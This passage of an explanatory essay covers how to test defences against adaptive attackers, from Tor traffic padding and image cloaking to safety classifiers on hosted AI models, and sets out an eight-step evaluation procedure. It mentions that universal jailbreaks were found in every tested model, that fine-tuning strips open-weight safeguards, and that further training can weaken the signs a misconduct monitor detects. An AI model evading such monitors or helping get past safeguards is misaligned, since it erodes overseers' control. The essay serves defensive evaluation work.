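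The approach also requires the company to notice the attack. An attacker who discovers a jailbreak and uses it sparingly may keep it working for a long time. Bug bounties help if honest researchers find flaws before criminals do.

Companies can also use a classifier as a monitor to check the model's own behaviour for signs of misconduct. Further training of the model can weaken the signs the monitor detects. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a report in May 2026 on how such oversight could degrade.

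### Do safeguards stop attackers or only delay them?

Government testers have evidence for both views. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The comparison covers only requests about biological misuse, and the institute found that protection varied between models and types of request. It also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the effort experts needed earlier may be a poor guide to the effort future attacks will need.

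Unlike an eavesdropper on Tor, a jailbreaker has to practise where the defender can see, risks losing the account, and loses the method once the company finds it. Those who expect detection, bans and updates to contain attackers can cite these differences. Others argue that such obstacles only make attacks harder, because every safeguard that has faced enough skilled attackers has eventually failed, and once one expert has developed an attack, others can copy it until the company responds.

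The evidence so far supports the claim that these defences make attacks harder more strongly than any claim that attackers can't get through. Slowing attackers down can still prevent some misuse. Suppose an attacker needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak, and the company blocks it 10 hours after its first use. An attacker who starts again each time has access for 10 hours in every 40, or a quarter of the time. If finding a jailbreak takes 300 hours, the attacker has access only about 3% of the time. That could make a project impractical for someone who needs the model's help over several months.

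Peng and colleagues say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate for harms that a single answer could cause. An attacker who wants only one answer may have it within minutes of finding the jailbreak, and the company can't take it back by retraining its classifier afterwards.

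## What the cases share and the test they support

In every case so far, the defender commits to a padding program, an altered recording or a set of weights before the attacker responds. The cases differ in what the attacker can then learn from, and in whether an update still helps once the attacker has a copy of the data.

| Case | What the defender fixes, and when | What the attacker learns from | Can the defender update it? | Adaptation that did the damage |
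|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic | Padding software, before each visit | Their own traffic with the padding on | For future traffic only | Retraining, with packet timing and more defended copies |
| Voices | The altered recording, when someone shares it | Other speech put through the same software | For new recordings only | Adapting a network that already recognised speakers |
| Photographs and artworks | The altered picture, when someone posts it | Pictures altered with the same tool | Not in saved copies | Training on altered pictures, cleaning them or using a newer model |
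| Attributes removed from vectors | The vectors, when someone shares them | Vectors from people whose attribute is public | For new vectors only | Training a new classifier, often a nonlinear one |
| Open-weight models | The weights, on release | The weights and any text | Not in downloaded copies | Repeated fine-tuning with different settings |
| Hosted AI models | The safety classifier, when it goes live | The service's answers and refusals | At any time | Revising failed attacks, especially by hand |

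The attacker can store the protected data and attack it again years later, except with hosted models, where a blocked answer never leaves the company's computers.

The adaptation needed to break a defence varied. Retraining the old network was enough against simple perturbations of Tor traffic, but breaking the simulated version of Walkie-Talkie also required using packet times. A test that only retrained one standard network would therefore have missed some of the worst weaknesses, a problem that researchers who attack image classifiers already knew about.

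### Lessons from image classifiers

With image classifiers, as with safety classifiers, the defender trains the model and the attacker searches for an input the model misclassifies. For image classifiers, that input is usually a slightly altered picture. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had argued that their defences would hold even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they left the attacker without a useful gradient but didn't remove the pictures that fool the model.

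Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of ten. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues got round such steps by running the picture through the real defence but calculating the gradient as if the step were absent or smoother. Against randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

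One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers' strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over random draws of the resizing and padding reduced accuracy to 0%. Extra defended copies help an attacker on Tor for much the same reason.

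In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a checklist for testing defences. They argue that weak testing is a large part of why so many published defences soon fail. Researchers have tuned the standard attacks to work against existing defences, so an attack may fail against a new defence only because its settings don't suit that defence. They also warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

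By 2020, the share of defences whose designers had at least tried to adapt their attacks had risen to nearly all, from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the designers' own, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general.

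Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. The 2018 attacks left a model trained this way with 47% accuracy and did not disprove its designers' claims. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

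### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Designers can see the standard attacks while they work, and they keep the version of their defence that does best against those attacks. Suppose a standard attack fails by accident against one useless defence in ten. A designer who tries 20 useless versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. An attack built after the defence is final avoids this problem. Athalye and colleagues compare using such an attack to evaluating a model on test data.

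Training against a weak attack can also make the defence itself worse. One of the nine defences from 2018 recoded each pixel's brightness as a string of ones and zeros, and its designers combined this with adversarial training. They measured 80% accuracy under their own attack. A stronger attack reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the recoding. The model had learned to resist only the weak attack. The same could happen to a Tor defence whose padding generator trains against a single network, so the test should include at least one attack that was not used to build the defence.

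### A test procedure

Combined with the way Mathews and colleagues re-tested Tor defences, this work supports the following procedure.

1. **Fix the defence.** Settle the code and settings, and write down what the attacker wants, knows and can observe. Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by using the system. If the designer changes the defence after seeing the results, the test starts again.

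2. **Separate training and test examples before applying the defence.** Suppose a researcher makes ten defended copies of each trace, mixes them all together and then sets aside a tenth for testing. Almost every test trace will have copies of the same visit in the training data, so the model can score well by recognising the visit instead of the site. Splitting the original traces first prevents this. The researcher also needs a third group of examples for choosing between attacks, because picking the winner on the test data would exaggerate its accuracy.

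3. **Draw fresh randomness.** Every defended copy needs its own random numbers, drawn in the same way for training and testing. If each user keeps a secret version of the defence, the attacker should train on many other versions. The test should then use versions that the attacker hasn't seen.

4. **Train to convergence on defended data.** Training should continue until the attacker stops improving on the examples set aside for choosing attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simple check for image attacks, which is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack gets any better. The same check works for training time.

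5. **Vary the architecture, the representation and the number of defended copies.** Three networks, three ways of describing the data and three numbers of copies give 27 combinations. The choices should differ substantially, since several nearly identical networks are likely to miss the same pattern.

6. **Plot accuracy against training size.** If accuracy is 60% with 100 traces per site, 68% with 200 and 76% with 400, the data gives no sign of a ceiling, and 76% is only the result for an attacker who stopped at 400. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the network may have reached its own limit before the defence's. Repeating the test with a larger network or a different representation helps to tell these apart.

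7. **Build one attack for this defence.** Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each paper and its code for reasons why the original test might have missed a weakness. They then tried the simplest attack that would exploit it, and revised the attack after each failure. On Tor, a good starting point is to list everything that the padding leaves unchanged. Someone other than the designer should preferably do this. They should also try the new attack on a defence already known to be weak, because an attack that can't break anything is no test.

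8. **Compare the result with any proven bound.** An attack that clearly exceeds the bound means that an assumption behind the proof is false for this data, or that test examples have leaked into training. If the best attack comes close to the bound, better attacks have little left to gain. A large gap leaves it unclear whether the attack is weak or the bound is loose. Carlini and colleagues add that proofs for image classifiers usually cover only the particular pictures examined, not new ones.

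For a safety classifier, searching for attacks takes the place of training, and the number of attempts takes the place of training size.

### Signs of a weak attacker

A low accuracy on defended data may come from a good defence or a bad attack. Several checks help to tell which.

The attacker should match the best published accuracy on similar undefended data. If it doesn't, the likely causes are too little training data, poor settings or a software error, and its score against the defence is little evidence of how well the defence works. In *The One-Page Setting*, a 2021 manuscript on Tor defences, the Deep Fingerprinting network detected only 86.5% of visits to a chosen page on undefended traffic, while the older k-FP attack detected 99.1%. The network had just 162 training traces for each task, so its poor results against the defences reflect its limited training more than the strength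 of the defences.

Passing this check isn't enough. In the same tests, CUMUL detected 97.7% of visits in undefended traffic but only 5.5% with WTF-PAD because, according to the manuscript, its training had failed to converge on the padded traffic. k-FP detected 97.6% of the same padded visits, so anyone relying on CUMUL alone would have thought WTF-PAD nearly perfect.

A retrained attacker should also do at least as well as the static one, since the attacker can always keep the old model. If it does clearly worse, its training has failed or its training data was processed differently from the test data, as happened with TrapFlow. Small differences can be due to chance, since the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 test traces is about 1.6 percentage points.

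The equivalent check for image attacks is that an attacker who can see inside the model should do no worse than one who can't. In the designers' own tests of the defence that recoded brightness, pictures computed against a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. This was already a sign that the full-access attack wasn't working properly.

More data or computing power should not make the attacker worse. If more training lowers accuracy on new examples, the model is probably memorising its training data, and the researcher should stop earlier or add more varied copies of that data. If more data lowers accuracy, the new traces may come from a different connection or an older version of the sites. The attacker's settings may also need to change as the dataset grows.

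A further check is to reduce the padding to zero and see whether the attack's accuracy returns to its undefended level. If it stays low, something other than the padding is stopping the attack, such as an input that cuts off most of the trace. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar test for image attacks. If there is no limit on how much the attacker may change the picture, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture with a different one.

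### What to report

A designer should report the undefended, static and retrained accuracies together, along with the overhead measured at the same settings. For voices or AI models, the overhead includes lost speech quality or refused harmless requests. The attack budget should include the number of original examples and defended copies, computing time, hours of human work and the number of settings the attackers tried. The designer should also report results for the worst-protected sites or people alongside the average.

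An invented result might read: "At 50% bandwidth overhead, the best of 27 standard attacks and one purpose-built attack identified 40% of visits to 95 sites, compared with 98% without the defence. Each attacker had 1,000 traces per site, up to 20 copies of each trace and 100 hours on one graphics processor." Another team can test that claim and see what a stronger attacker might add.

When an image defence is tested against several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting it as beaten on a picture if any of them succeeds. This is reasonable when the attacker can see which attempt worked, as a jailbreaker can, but an eavesdropper on Tor can't see that. If three attackers guessed independently and at random between two sites, at least one would be right 87.5% of the time, but someone who had to choose between their guesses would still be right only half the time. For Tor, the researcher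 therefore has to fix a rule for combining the attacks before looking at the test labels.

Designers should compare their defence with the re-tested results for earlier ones, not the original claims. They should also release their code and trained models so that outsiders can easily repeat the tests, since Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Tests on hosted AI models are harder to repeat because, as Rando and colleagues point out, companies often update these models without saying so. Results for a hosted model should therefore be reported with at least the date of the test and, where possible, the model version.

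### The objection that the attacker is unrealistic

An attacker with unlimited data, time and knowledge can defeat almost any practical defence. If defences had to withstand such an attacker, Tor might never deploy one. Mathews and colleagues, whose re-tests damaged the reputations of several defences, themselves argue against waiting for a perfect one. Even a modest fall in the attack's accuracy can cause many more false alarms, which may deter some censors from using it. A deployed defence also gives designers something to improve on.

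*The One-Page Setting* argues that designers should assume conditions that favour the attacker, who may need to recognise only one page. Under those conditions, k-FP detected 91% of visits to the page despite Tamaraw, one of the strongest and highest-overhead defences, but it also flagged 21.4% of other visits. If one visit in a thousand is to that page, only 0.4% of the alarms are correct. If the attacker already suspects the user and half the visits are to that page, 81% are correct, so the same result could be harmless to most users but serious for a few.

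The procedure doesn't require an unlimited attacker. Many of the adaptations that weakened defences required few resources, such as retraining an existing network or adding packet times to its input. A test can also leave out abilities that real attackers lack. Designers may reasonably assume that a malicious guard sees only one of several paths, as long as they claim protection only against such attackers.

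Limits on effort are harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is convincing for differences of seconds, but less so when breaking a safeguard takes weeks of expert work or large amounts of new training data. In those cases delay may be most of what the defence offers, and the designer should report the attacker's success at several budgets instead of declaring a pass at a single limit.

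The test can also compare defences rather than pass or fail each one. A defence that lowers a strong attacker's accuracy from 95% to 80% may be worth using if it adds little traffic, but may be a poor choice if another defence lowers accuracy to 60% with the same added traffic. Testing both against a weak attacker could rank them in the wrong order.
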